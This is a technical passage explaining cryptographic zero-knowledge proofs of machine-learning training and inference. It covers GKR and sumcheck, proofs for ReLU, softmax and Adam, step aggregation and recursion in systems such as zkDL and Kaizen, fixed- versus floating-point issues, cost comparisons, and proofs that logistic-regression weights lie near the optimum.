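If A holds the outputs of an earlier layer, the trainer doesn't have to commit to A. The parties can treat "A equals 8 at this point" as a new claim and run another sumcheck, which reduces it to a claim about the layer before that. The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, repeats this from the output back to the inputs, where the verifier checks the final claim against commitments. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026) applies GKR to a form of transformer by treating each backbone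 layer as one layer of field arithmetic.

Every addition or multiplication takes two numbers from the layer before, so each sumcheck ends with two claims about that layer, each at a different point. Left alone, the claims would double at every layer and reach about a million after 20 layers. GKR combines each pair by drawing a line through the two points and continuing with a claim about one random point on that line (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*). Apart from the time needed to read the input, the verifier's work then grows with the number of layers, but only with the logarithm of the number of operations.

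GKR requires additions and multiplications all the way through, and neural networks interrupt them at almost every layer.

### ReLU and its gradient

ReLU, a function commonly applied between layers, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. To prove whether a number is negative, the trainer again splits it into binary digits, but gives the highest digit a negative weight. With six digits, the weights are −32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, so 010110 means 22 and 110110 means −10. The first digit is 1 exactly when the number is negative, so the output of ReLU is (1 − first digit) × number, which is an ordinary equation.

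zkReLU, the part of zkDL that handles this, uses the same digits to prove both the sign and the rounding. Suppose the scale is 4, so the last two digits of 010110 are the fraction. The digits before them, 0101, give 5, and the first fractional digit is 1, so the trainer rounds up to 6.

In the backward pass, ReLU keeps the gradient where its input was positive and sets it to zero elsewhere. The equation multiplies the gradient by the same factor as in the forward pass, (1 − first digit), so the trainer can't use different signs in the two passes. The gradient also has to be rounded, so it needs its own digits.

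The drawback is the number of digits the trainer has to commit to. For a layer with 4,096 outputs, a batch of 64 examples and 48-digit numbers, that is about 12.6 million digits for the forward pass and as many again for the backward pass. Earlier systems avoided this by replacing ReLU with a square or another polynomial, but Sun and colleagues point out that the proof then covers a different architecture, which may not train as well.

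### Softmax and lookup tables

Softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. No short polynomial equals the exponential function, so proof systems use a public table of inputs and rounded outputs, and the trainer proves that every pair it used appears in the table.

Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *zkLoRA*, use a method based on fractions. Suppose the table contains 2, 3, 5 and 7, and the trainer used 3, 5 and 3. It commits to these three values and to how often each table entry occurs: 0, 2, 1 and 0 times. The verifier then picks a random number β, and the proof shows that

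1/(β+3) + 1/(β+5) + 1/(β+3) = 2/(β+3) + 1/(β+5)

The left side contains the used values, and the right side contains the table entries with their counts. For β = 1, both sides are 2/3. If the trainer had used 4, the left side would include 1/(β+4), and no counts could make the two sides equal for more than a few values of β. The trainer has to commit to the counts before β is chosen, since it could otherwise choose them to fit β. To look up an input-output pair, the proof first combines the two into one number with another random multiplier.

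A lookup table of exponentials has 65,536 entries for 16-bit inputs, but would have 4.3 billion for 32-bit inputs. The trainer can split a long input into two parts and look up each in a small table, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. This adds a multiplication and another rounding. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) instead approximates softmax over a limited range and fixes the permitted error in advance. The table or approximation becomes part of the training specification, because changing it changes the resulting weights.

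The gradient of softmax needs no further exponentials. For next-token prediction, the gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is the list of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct token.

### The backward pass

If a layer multiplies its inputs A by its weights W to produce Z, the backward pass starts with the gradient for Z, written G. It then calculates two more matrix products:

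gradient for W = Aᵀ × G

gradient for A = G × Wᵀ

(The T swaps rows and columns.) In the one-weight model, the line g = ex is the first of these products with one-by-one matrices. Sumcheck works for these products as it does for the forward pass, so a training step needs about three matrix proofs per layer, while running the model needs only one. The proof must also use the same A and W in the forward and backward passes, which the commitments enforce.

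Training is also harder to prove than inference because the weights change at every step. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), the prover prepares a proof for a weight matrix once and reuses it for later multiplications, which works only while the weights stay fixed.

Fine-tuning with LoRA reduces the computation that must be proved, because most of the weights stay fixed and need no gradient or update. This removes one of the three large matrix products per layer. The other two remain, since the gradient still has to pass through the fixed weights to reach the small trained matrices in earlier layers. Liao and colleagues prove the forward pass, backward pass and updates for this kind of fine-tuning.

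### The optimiser

Plain gradient descent needs only one multiplication and one rounding per weight. Adam is harder. Apart from small corrections, it updates its two running averages and the weight as follows:

m′ = 0.9m + 0.1g

v′ = 0.999v + 0.001g²

w′ = w − ηm′/√v′

The trainer can supply a square root or quotient and prove that it is correct. For the whole-number square root of 10, it supplies 3 and shows that 3² ≤ 10 < 4². To divide 17 by 3, it supplies 5 with remainder 2 and shows that 17 = 3 × 5 + 2, with the remainder between 0 and 2. It proves each inequality with a range proof. Lookup tables are an alternative, and *zkLLMPoT* uses them for the inverse square roots in a transformer's normalisation layers.

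Each weight then needs about five range proofs per step, one each for the two averages, the root, the quotient and the final multiplication. A model with a billion weights needs about five billion per step, however small the batch is, so a larger batch needs fewer of these proofs per example.

### Joining the steps

To prove the whole run, the trainer must also show that each step starts with the weights and optimiser state from the end of the previous one, and that every batch comes from the committed dataset in the prescribed order. The trainer can meet the first condition by using the same commitment for the end of one step and the start of the next. For the second, the equations can include a check of the batch's Merkle path. A run of a million steps would still produce a million proofs.

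zkDL, by Sun and colleagues, combines many training steps into one proof after training ends. The trainer already has to commit to the values before and after each ReLU, which splits the computation into pieces that don't have to be proved in training order. zkDL can therefore stack all the matrix products of the same size, from every layer and step, and prove them together. Eight layers and 128 steps give 1,024 products. Giving each product a ten-bit index adds ten rounds to a single sumcheck, which replaces 1,024 separate sumchecks.

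The underlying principle is that one random combination can check many equations. If A = B and C = D are both true, then (A − B) + r(C − D) is zero for every r, but if either equation is false, the sum is zero for at most one value of r.

Aggregation requires the trainer to store or recompute the intermediate values of every step in the stack. In zkDL, longer runs also still produce larger proofs that take longer to verify, because the size of its commitments grows with the square root of the amount of data.

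Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this growth with Kaizen, a system that proves each step with a GKR-style protocol and then composes the proofs recursively. Checking a proof is itself a computation, so the trainer can write it as equations too. The proof for step 701 then establishes two things:

- Step 701 leads from the weights committed after step 700 to the new ones.
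- The verifier would accept the proof for step 700.

The proof for step 700 covers step 699 in the same way, and so on back to the start. The verifier only has to check the last proof, whose size doesn't depend on the number of steps. A trainer who cheated at step 701 could not produce a valid proof for that step or any later one. This technique is called incrementally verifiable computation, and *Zecale* (2020) credits it to a 2008 paper by Valiant. The trainer doesn't have to fix the number of steps in advance, so they can stop whenever the model is good enough and already have a proof.

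The drawback is that every step must also prove the verifier's work on the previous proof. Much of that work is checking polynomial commitments, and *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023) explains that Kaizen merges these checks to reduce it. A later version of Kaizen also joins proofs in a tree. With a tree, once the trainer has saved the states between steps, separate machines can prove different steps at the same time and then merge neighbouring proofs in pairs. For 1,024 steps, this takes ten levels of merging.

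### Fixed-point proofs and floating-point training

These proofs cover fixed-point arithmetic, but GPUs normally train in floating point. The two round differently, so the same training run can produce quite different weights in each. If a trainer repeats a floating-point run in fixed point to generate the proof, the proof covers only the fixed-point model, not the floating-point one a customer might receive.

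The mismatch also arises in proofs that leave out the training steps. *zkLLMPoT* proves its claim about a copy of the model whose weights it has converted to whole numbers, so it doesn't have to encode floating-point arithmetic. Someone still has to show that the copy behaves like the model in use.

The cleanest solution is to train in the arithmetic that the proof uses and deliver those weights. *Computational Attestations of Polynomial Integrity Towards Verifiable Back-Propagation* (Ray and El Jazmi, 2025) uses fixed-point decimals because they take less computation than floating point. But fixed point uses the same unit throughout, while floating point adapts its unit to the size of each number, so small values can round to zero in fixed point. With a scale of 2¹⁶, the unit is about 0.000015. A learning rate of 0.0001 and a gradient of 0.01 give an update of 0.000001, which rounds to zero,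 so the weight doesn't change. Adam's average of squared gradients can easily be 10⁻⁸, which also rounds to zero and causes a division by zero. A finer unit or a separate scale for each quantity solves this, but every additional digit makes the range proofs larger.

Gensyn showed with its 8-bit matrix products that large-scale training can be done at least partly in whole numbers. CertiSum's exact sums would also suit a finite field because they don't round intermediate results.

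### Writing the floating-point rules into the proof

A trainer could instead keep the usual training arithmetic and prove every floating-point rounding. Numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart in 32-bit floating point, so the equation for rounding 10⁸ + 1 to 10⁸ is

100,000,001 = 8 × 12,500,000 + 1

The trainer has to prove that the discarded part is no more than half of 8. It also has to prove that 8 is the right spacing by showing that the result lies between 2²⁶ and 2²⁷.

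Proving every rounding the GPU performs would match its result bit for bit, but the trainer could no longer use the shortcut for matrix products. Freivalds' test and sumcheck work because C is exactly AB. When the GPU rounds after every addition, C is only close to AB, so an honest result fails the test. The trainer then has to prove each addition separately, in the order the GPU used. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, that is about 69 billion roundings, compared with about 17 million when the trainer rounds only the finished entries. The trainer and verifier must also know the chip's exact rounding rules.

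Proving only that each result lies within a stated error of the exact one takes less computation. The shortcut works again, because the trainer can prove the exact product in the field and then prove that the GPU's answer is close to it. But a dishonest trainer can choose any result inside the margin, as it could with proof-of-learning. The check now covers every step, so it catches large departures, but small ones in a consistent direction can still go undetected.

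### Sumcheck with approximate numbers

Bitan and colleagues remove the finite field. In their protocol, the trainer and verifier exchange real or complex numbers of limited precision, and the verifier accepts each equation if the two sides differ by at most a small tolerance, δ. The aim is to reject any claimed sum that is wrong by more than a larger amount, Δ.

The usual security argument fails here. When the trainer claimed 71 instead of 70, its false polynomial differed from the true one by x. In a field, all that matters is whether this difference is zero, which happens at only one point. If the verifier instead picks a real number between 0 and 1, the error shrinks from 1 to x, typically about a half. After ten such rounds, the error may be only a thousandth of its original size and could fall within the tolerance, even though the trainer was never lucky.

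Bitan and colleagues limit this with results from approximation theory. A polynomial of low degree that is large somewhere on an interval can be close to zero on only a small part of it, so the error is unlikely to shrink very far. The chance of escape is at most about

vd/|S| + 2ᵛ × ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c)

The first term is the classical bound, and the second covers gradual shrinking. The constant c is about 3d for real numbers and 2d for complex numbers, so the protocol works better with complex ones.

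The remedy is to make δ much smaller than Δ, which requires more precise arithmetic. For a sum of about a billion products, the protocol needs 111 additional binary digits to reject a false claim half the time, and 227 to reduce the chance of accepting it to less than one in a billion. Ordinary 32-bit floating point has only 24 binary digits of precision. The parties could combine several machine numbers to represent each longer one, but the numbers a GPU produces in normal training would not be precise enough for the proof's messages.

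Removing the live verifier requires still more precision, because a dishonest trainer can retry each round until the error shrinks a little further. By the paper's bound for this case, the same sum would need roughly 7,700 additional digits for 128-bit security. Bitan and colleagues conjecture that repeating the protocol many times in parallel could achieve high security without raising the precision of each copy. They also leave open how to build polynomial commitments that tolerate approximation, which a trainer would need to keep the weights secret in the usual way.

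Their protocol covers a single sum. Das and colleagues extend it to layered computations by chaining layers as GKR does. The random point on GKR's line would generally fall outside the set of complex numbers for which the error bounds hold, so they combine the two claims in a way that keeps both original points. They also set the tolerances by working backwards from the input, so that a large error in the output stays detectable at every layer. They obtain zero-knowledge proofs by proving that the approximate verifier would have accepted. The computations consist only of additions and multiplications, so ReLU, softmax and Adam's square root would still need separate treatment.

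The required precision grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers, and treating a training run as one computation means counting the layers of every step. Such a proof would also compare the final weights with those of a run without rounding, and an honest floating-point run may end far from them. Applying the method to one step at a time, starting each step from the weights the GPU produced, is therefore more realistic. This keeps the precision manageable but gives a dishonest trainer a new margin of error at every step. Bitan and colleagues note that if the prover can control the direction of the errors, a separate numerical analysis must establish how much the prover could change the result, and that this analysis is especially difficult for machine learning.

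## What do cryptographic proofs of training cost?

Proving a training step usually takes hundreds to thousands of times as long as computing it. Researchers have mostly tested proofs of complete gradient steps, which update every weight, on networks with up to about ten million weights. For models with billions of weights, they have proved only fine-tuning with small adapters.

Garg and colleagues proved the training of a logistic regression model, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability. zkDL and Kaizen prove the training of deep networks. VeriLoRA, which Liao and colleagues first presented as zkLoRA, covers fine-tuning with LoRA adapters, and VeriDP covers differentially private training. The table's figures for VeriLoRA and VeriDP were measured by Xia and colleagues, and the rest come from the systems' designers.

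| System | Model, batch and hardware | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time | What one proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues (2023) | Logistic regression, about 1,000 weights, 262,144 records | 70 minutes | Under 350 MB | 27 s | Whole run |
| zkDL (2023), single steps | Fully connected network, 10 million weights, batch of 64, one A100 GPU | 6.2 s per step | 282 kB | 6.3 s | One step |
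| zkDL, combined steps | Same | 0.86 s per step | 9 kB per step | 0.19 s per step | 1,024 steps |
| Kaizen (2024) | VGG-11 image classifier, 10 million weights, batch of 16 | 15 minutes per step | 1.63 MB | 0.13 s | All steps so far |
| VeriLoRA (2025) | Adapters on a 7-billion-parameter model, 2,048 tokens, one A100 | 253 s per step | Not reported | 40 s | One step |
| VeriLoRA | Adapters on a 13-billion-parameter model, 2,048 tokens, one A100 | 327 s per step | Not reported | 47 s | One step |
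| VeriDP (2026) | Fully connected network, 102,000 weights, CPU | 10.6 s per step | 3.9 kB | 0.00015 s | One step |

The proof sizes for zkDL include its commitments.

### A one-second run that takes over an hour to prove

Some of the overhead in Garg and colleagues' logistic regression comes from the 128-bit finite field that their proof requires. Processors have no built-in arithmetic for such numbers, so training took 11.5 seconds in the field, compared with about one second for ordinary training. The part of the proof that depends on the model took 518 seconds, which is 45 times as long as training in the field and about 500 times as long as ordinary training.

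Checks on the data took another 3,690 seconds, which brings the total to about 4,200 times the training time. The trainer can reuse these checks when training another model on the same data or proving something else about it. Garg and colleagues did not time a preparatory phase that can run before the data exists.

The 350 MB proof is large because it combines two techniques. The first produces short proofs for additions and multiplications. The second handles rounding: the trainer simulates several parties who each hold part of the numbers, then reveals what a few of them, chosen by the verifier, saw. This makes rounding much faster to prove but leaves more data to send. It also lets the trainer read the record of the computation from disk in pieces. An earlier attempt to prove the training of a linear model with a general-purpose system ran out of memory with only 2,000 records.

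SUMMER (2025) extends proofs of training to recurrent networks, which read their input one element at a time. Allen and colleagues describe ZkAudit (2024) as a system in which the trainer first proves that the committed weights came from training on the committed data. Auditors can later ask for proofs of other claims about the same data and weights, such as the result of a fairness test, without a new proof of training.

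### Why Kaizen and zkDL differ a thousandfold

Sun and colleagues report that zkDL proves a training step in less than a second, while Abbaszadeh and colleagues report 15 minutes for Kaizen. Both networks have about ten million weights. zkDL's batches were four times as large, so Kaizen took roughly 4,000 times as long per training image.

Part of the gap between zkDL and Kaizen comes from combining steps. zkDL needs less than a second per step only if the trainer proves at least 16 steps together, which gives the GPU more work in parallel. A step proved alone takes 6.2 seconds, or 49 seconds if the trainer also proves its layers one after another. Combining more than 16 steps doesn't make proving faster, because the GPU's memory is full and data has to move in and out. For single steps, zkDL is about 145 times faster than Kaizen. Different versions of the zkDL paper report different results,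 and the figures here come from the second version.

The networks also differ in structure. zkDL's test network is fully connected, so it uses each weight once per image. VGG-11 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image and reuses the same weights at every position. For an image of 32 × 32 pixels, a layer with 64 filters produces 65,536 outputs, eight times as many as all eight hidden layers of zkDL's network together. The proof has to show that each output was rounded correctly, so two networks with the same number of weights can need very different amounts of proving.

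Kaizen's recursion also adds work for the trainer, but the verifier needs only the last proof. After a million steps, Kaizen's verifier would still need 130 milliseconds to check a 1.63 MB proof. zkDL's verifier needs 0.19 seconds and 9 kB per step, so it would need about 53 hours and 9 GB for a million. Abbaszadeh and colleagues report that Kaizen is 24 times faster than general-purpose recursive proofs, which would take about six hours per step.

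Finally, zkDL uses code written specially for an A100 GPU. Xia and colleagues found that the advantage of GPUs over CPUs varied by three orders of magnitude across the basic operations of such proofs. Only a test of both systems on the same network and machine could show how much of the gap comes from better cryptography.

### From one step to a whole run

One pass over 50,000 images in batches of 16 takes 3,125 steps. Kaizen needs 15 minutes to prove each step, so it would need about 33 days to prove one pass. The image classifiers used to test proof-of-learning made 200 passes over a dataset of this size, which Kaizen would need nearly 18 years to prove. zkDL needs 0.84 seconds for each batch of 64, so it would need 11 minutes for one pass and about 36 hours for 200, but those figures are for a network that is much easier to prove.

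For comparison, the honest CIFAR-10 run that Zhang and colleagues timed took 0.06 seconds per step, with batches eight times as large. Their network and hardware were different, but the timing suggests that Kaizen's proof takes at least 10,000 times as long as the training step.

The trainer can shorten the wait by using more machines. With the version of Kaizen that joins proofs in a tree, 33 machines could prove one pass in about a day, plus the time to merge the proofs. The total computation would stay the same or rise slightly.

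Larger batches can reduce the total proving time. When Sun and colleagues raised the batch size from 16 to 64, the time to prove one step rose only from 6.0 to 6.2 seconds, probably because most of the work concerns the weights and their gradients, whose number doesn't depend on the batch size. A pass through the data in batches of 64 needs a quarter as many steps as one in batches of 16, so it takes about a quarter as long to prove. But batch size also affects how well a model learns, so the trainer can't choose it just to speed up proving.

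Differentially private training gains less from large batches because the trainer must clip each example's gradient separately and prove that it did so. Xia and colleagues cite a reported time for VeriDP of 0.34 to 8.5 seconds per example on one CPU core, for models with up to 11.2 million weights. At 8.5 seconds, one pass over 50,000 examples would take nearly five days. *zkLLMPoT* mentions an earlier system for differentially private training that took around 100 hours on CIFAR-10.

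### Fine-tuning models with billions of weights

LoRA makes it feasible to prove the fine-tuning of much larger models. VeriLoRA reports 122 to 249 seconds per step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, plus a one-time 156 to 554 seconds to commit to the fixed weights. Xia and colleagues report similar measurements, but the two papers are not fully independent because Wang is an author of both. At 253 seconds per step, proving a 1,000-step run on the 7-billion-parameter model would take about three days.

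It is less clear how much slower this is than ordinary fine-tuning. VeriLoRA reports a slowdown of about 1,000 times, but Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,100 times, depending on the length of the input. The highest figure implies that an ordinary step took 253 ÷ 11,100 = 0.023 seconds, which is too fast for the whole model. A LoRA step with 7 billion weights and 2,048 tokens needs about 57 trillion operations, because each weight and token requires two operations in the forward pass and two more to carry the gradient back. An A100 has a rated peak of 312 trillion operations per second, so the step would take at least 0.18 seconds.

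The ordinary step they timed must therefore have covered only part of the model. If the proof covered the whole model, the slowdown is at most a factor of about 1,400, which fits the designers' figure. If the proof covered only one of the 32 layers, as the inference proofs in the same comparison did, the measured ratio may be right, but proving a full step would then take more than two hours.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* reports shorter times of 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four GPUs, with verification in under 0.2 seconds. Xia and colleagues note that it doesn't report the model's size, so its speed is hard to compare with VeriLoRA's.

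### Checking the proof can take longer than training

Some cryptographic proofs of training take longer to check than the computation they verify, although people often describe these proofs as slow to produce but fast to check. Kaizen fits that description, since its verifier checks a whole training run in 130 milliseconds. The verifier of Garg and colleagues, however, needs 27 seconds to check a run that took one second, and VeriLoRA's needs 40 seconds to check a step that an A100 could probably repeat in less than one second.

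A verifier who has suitable hardware and is allowed to see the data and weights would save time by rerunning such a step. These proofs are useful when the data or weights must stay secret. Combining steps or using recursion could reduce the verifier's work in VeriLoRA, but the trainer would then have more to prove.

### Where the time goes

The trainer calculates every intermediate value in the finite field and commits to these values. It then runs the sumchecks and lookups, and finally opens the commitments at the random points the verifier chose.

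This table shows how the balance shifts as the input gets longer, based on Xia and colleagues' measurements of VeriLoRA for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Part of the proof | 64 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Opening commitments to fixed weights | 11.5 s | 11.5 s |
| Opening commitments to intermediate values | 6.2 s | 54.6 s |
| Calculating intermediate values | 1.4 s | 40 s |
| Whole proof | 38 s | 253 s |

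Lookups took another 27% to 39% of the time. The first row doesn't change with input length because the number of weights is fixed, so a trainer can spread this overhead over more tokens by using longer inputs.

Full training would take longer to prove than LoRA fine-tuning. With LoRA, the trainer commits to the fixed weights once, but in full training every weight changes at every step, so the trainer has to commit to the whole model again each time. If each commitment took 156 to 554 seconds, as VeriLoRA's one-off commitment does, the time per step would more than double. The trainer would also have to prove the gradient and the optimiser update for every weight.

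The breakdown of time differs in other proof systems. In a test of the Expander system on one transformer block, sumchecks took 80% to 85% of the time, and commitments and openings took less than 6%. In ZKTorch, tested on a smaller piece of a network, commitments alone took 56%. When Xia and colleagues ran Expander with commitments based on hashes instead of elliptic curves, proving took about a third less time and verification about 60% less, but the proof was seven times as large. The two versions also used different finite fields, so the commitments may not explain the whole difference.

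Whether a proof can run at all often depends on memory. Training normally stores numbers in 16 bits, while many proof systems use field elements of about 256 bits. For one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model, VeriLoRA allocates about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. It can run on an 80 GB GPU only because it processes one layer at a time and reuses the memory. A 13-billion-parameter model needed 56 GB at its peak, so it would not fit on a 40 GB A100. Moving data took at most 8% of the proving time in the systems where Xia and colleagues measured it, so faster connections alone would help little.

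### What faster hardware could save

Speeding up one part of a proof has a limited effect on the total time. If a chip could open VeriLoRA's commitments instantly, the proof for 2,048 tokens would take 187 seconds instead of 253, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Chimera, a GPU design covered by Xia and colleagues, made sumchecks about eight times faster, but the whole proof only 1.27 to 1.64 times faster.

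Software changes can also cancel each other out. Xia and colleagues made four changes to zkLLM, a system for proving inference. Keeping the program running between stages saved 2.3 seconds, and keeping intermediate values on the GPU saved 1.3. But a method meant to speed up elliptic-curve sums added 1.3 seconds, and a new way of calculating the intermediate values added 2.2. The total time went from 29.1 to 29.0 seconds.

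Chips designed for the whole proof could bring larger speedups. The NoCap paper reports that its chip is 586 times faster than a 32-core CPU. But comparisons with CPUs overstate the possible gain for training proofs that already run on GPUs. SZKP, another chip design, is more than 400 times faster than a CPU but only 12 times faster than a GPU. If a chip made every part of VeriLoRA's proof 12 times faster, a thousandfold slowdown would still be about eightyfold.

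It is also unclear whether these gains would carry over to language models. Of the 20 hardware designs that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only three were tested on neural networks, all of them convolutional. None of the designs focuses on lookups for nonlinear functions, which take about a third of VeriLoRA's time. Companies may also hesitate to build specialised chips, because proof systems change so quickly that a chip could be out of date before it ships. Reusing the matrix units in existing AI chips avoids this risk. TensorZKP does this on GPUs, and its designers report a 36-fold speed-up over ordinary GPU code on general computations.

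Training in whole numbers that suit the finite field would also reduce proving time, because the trainer could keep the intermediate values from training instead of recalculating them. For VeriLoRA with 2,048 tokens, this would save at most 16% of the proving time on the 7-billion-parameter model and 19% on the 13-billion-parameter one. It could save up to 44% in zkLLM, where recalculation takes up a larger share of the proving time.

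### Why inference is easier to prove

Proofs that a model produced a particular reply have become much faster. Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype for such proofs, on 2 November 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* reports a speed of about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. FlashProve uses about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary serving, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check on a CPU.

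According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic says an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model. At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve would need about nine seconds. These are the developers' own measurements, and the prototype handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time.

An overhead of 70 to 95 times would be much lower than VeriLoRA's thousandfold slowdown, but FlashProve relies on several features of inference that training lacks. The most important is that the weights never change. FlashProve takes about 39 minutes to commit to them, and the commitment serves roughly 16 million requests, so this work adds less than a thousandth of a second per request. Repeating it after each of 100,000 training steps would take more than seven years on the same machine. Someone designing a system for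 training would look for a way to update the commitment with less computation, but couldn't avoid the work altogether.

FlashProve also benefits because Llama 4 Maverick is a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few parts of the network. *Sable* (2026), which describes a competing system, reports that each token uses 16.15 billion of the 400.7 billion parameters, or about 4%. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for commercial services, has the same advantage, since its prover never reads the experts that a reply didn't use. But a large training batch contains so many different tokens that together they use nearly all the experts. The optimiser then updates all of those weights. With Adam, each weight's update needs about five range proofs, which comes to about two trillion per step for 400 billion weights. Training also needs about three matrix proofs per layer, compared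 with one in inference.

Low precision is another problem for proofs of training. FlashProve's proofs cover an integer version of the model, made from a release with 4-bit weights. This can work well for replies, because a model with heavily rounded weights often still gives good answers. But a 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, and most training updates are far too small to move it from one value to the next. Trainers who use 4-bit arithmetic therefore normally keep a more precise copy of the weights for the updates, and a proof of training would have to cover that copy.

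A provider can also prove only the replies that someone questions, because skipping the others doesn't weaken those proofs. A trainer has to prove every step, because one unproved step is enough to swap in different weights.

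## Can the result be proved without proving the steps?

The trainer could prove something about the final weights alone instead of proving every training step. That leaves one statement to prove, however long the run was. Such a proof can determine the weights of simple models almost completely, but for deep networks it can currently show little more than the model's score on chosen inputs.

In *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (2025), Tan, Gascón and colleagues prove that a model is close to the optimum, meaning the weights that minimize the training objective on the committed data. They tested this on logistic regression and on support vector machines (SVMs), which separate two classes with a flat boundary.

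Besides speed, they wanted to prevent a trainer from exploiting the proof by choosing its random seed. On each of five datasets, they trained 1,000 logistic regression models that differed only in the seed. They counted a prediction as confident if its probability was below 0.45 or above 0.55. Depending on the dataset, between 1.5% and 13.5% of confident predictions switched to the other class under at least one seed. A lender could therefore choose a seed that rejects a particular applicant and still truthfully prove every training step.

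The verifier could supply the seed, but the trainer might then need a separate run for each verifier. Deriving the seed from the commitment to the data doesn't solve the problem either, because the trainer can keep changing the random string in the commitment until it gets a convenient seed.

The size of the effect is hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. On one of the datasets, 1,000 models trained for 1,000 passes all came within 0.00001 of the optimum, and models that close together would agree on almost every confident prediction. The attack presumably relied on runs that ended much further from the optimum.

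### Why a small gradient means a nearby optimum

The optimum is usually impossible to calculate exactly, so the proof uses the gradient instead. In the one-weight model, the loss ½(3w − 5)² has the gradient 9w − 15, which is zero at the optimum, w = 5/3. The gradient changes by 9 for each unit change in w, and this rate is the curvature, μ. After one training step, w is 1.7 and the gradient is 0.3, so the optimum must be 0.3 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.033 away, which matches the actual distance, 1.7 − 5/3.

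In most models the curvature varies from place to place. A loss is strongly convex if its curvature is at least some positive μ everywhere and in every direction. At a distance D from the optimum, the gradient then has a size of at least μD, so

distance to the optimum ≤ size of the gradient ÷ μ

With many weights, strong convexity means that

(∇L(w) − ∇L(w\*)) · (w − w\*) ≥ μ‖w − w\*‖²

Here ∇L is the gradient, w\* is the optimum, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The gradient at w\* is zero, and the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The left side is therefore at most ‖∇L(w)‖ × ‖w − w\*‖, and dividing both sides by ‖w − w\*‖ gives the bound.

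The verifier also needs a value for μ, which for logistic regression depends on the unknown optimum. To solve this, Tan and colleagues add a common regularisation term to the loss, (λ/2)‖w‖², which penalises large weights. This term raises the curvature by λ everywhere. The rest of the loss never curves downwards, so μ is at least λ, a value both parties know.

Using λ instead of μ can make the bound loose. With λ = 1, the gradient in the one-weight model becomes 10w − 15, so the optimum is 1.5 and the curvature is 10. At w = 1.52, the gradient is 0.2, and dividing it by λ gives a bound of 0.2, ten times the true distance of 0.02. The trainer can tighten the bound by training longer, which shrinks the gradient. A larger λ would also tighten it, but the penalty has already moved the optimum from 5/3 to 1.5, and too large a penalty makes the model worse.

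### How closeness limits the predictions

The S-shaped function that logistic regression uses to produce probabilities has a slope of at most ¼. If a model is within ε of the optimum, its probability for a record x is therefore within ¼ × ‖x‖ × ε of the optimal model's. For ε = 0.01 and ‖x‖ = 8, the difference is at most 0.02. This is too small to reverse a confident prediction, meaning one whose probability is at least 0.05 away from one half.

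Tan and colleagues also tested 1,000 random models within 0.01 of the optimum on each dataset. None reversed a confident prediction, although up to 16% of the unconfident ones changed in at least one model. At a distance of 0.1, up to 3.1% of the confident predictions changed too. A dishonest trainer wouldn't choose a model at random, so the formula is a safer guide than this test. At ε = 0.01 it rules out a reversal for most records, but not for unusual records with a length above 20.

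### What the proof of closeness costs

The trainer calculates the gradient over the whole committed dataset once and proves that its length is at most λε. Rounding is part of the specification in a proof of steps, but here it could make the gradient look smaller than it is and lead the verifier to accept a false claim. The proof therefore keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number and rounds both outwards. For example, if a product lies between 0.48 and 0.65, rounding to one decimal place gives limits of 0.4 and 0.7. For the S-shaped function, the proof uses one set of straight lines below the curve and another above it. The stated distance is therefore never too small, though it may be larger than the true distance.

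The following results are for logistic regression, on two 16-core machines.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Proved distance | Time | Data sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 30,162 | 44 | 0.0073 | 13 minutes | 4.3 GB |
| Bank | 45,211 | 51 | 0.0084 | 23 minutes | 11.7 GB |
| Chess, smaller | 524,287 | 19 | 0.0077 | 1.7 hours | 139 GB |
| Chess, larger | 1,048,575 | 19 | 0.0080 | 3.4 hours | 203 GB |
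| Heart | 246,013 | 121 | 0.0081 | 4.9 hours | 106 GB |

On the Adult dataset, the approximations alone added 0.0066 to 0.0082 to the distance, which is nearly all of the proved distance. Using more, shorter straight lines would reduce this error with little extra computation. For SVMs, the proved distances ranged from 0.007 to 0.061, so the guarantee is weaker on some datasets.

Tan and colleagues compared their method with proving all 1,000 passes of training step by step. When they wrote both proofs as logic gates that work on single bits, the step-by-step proof was about 246 times as large, so one proof of closeness is as large as a step-by-step proof of about four passes. They estimate that the step-by-step proof would be only about four times as large in field arithmetic, which most proofs for neural networks use. One proof of closeness would then be as large as a step-by-step proof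 of 220 to 270 passes, and for runs shorter than that, the step-by-step proof would be smaller.

They also estimate that the system of Garg and colleagues would need 145 hours for 1,000 passes over data similar to the Heart dataset, about 30 times the 4.9 hours for their own proof. This comparison is rough because the two systems use different cryptography.

### Why the bound fails for deep networks

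Training some neural networks, including two-layer ReLU networks, is equivalent to solving a convex problem. But Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't apply to the networks that Kaizen targets.

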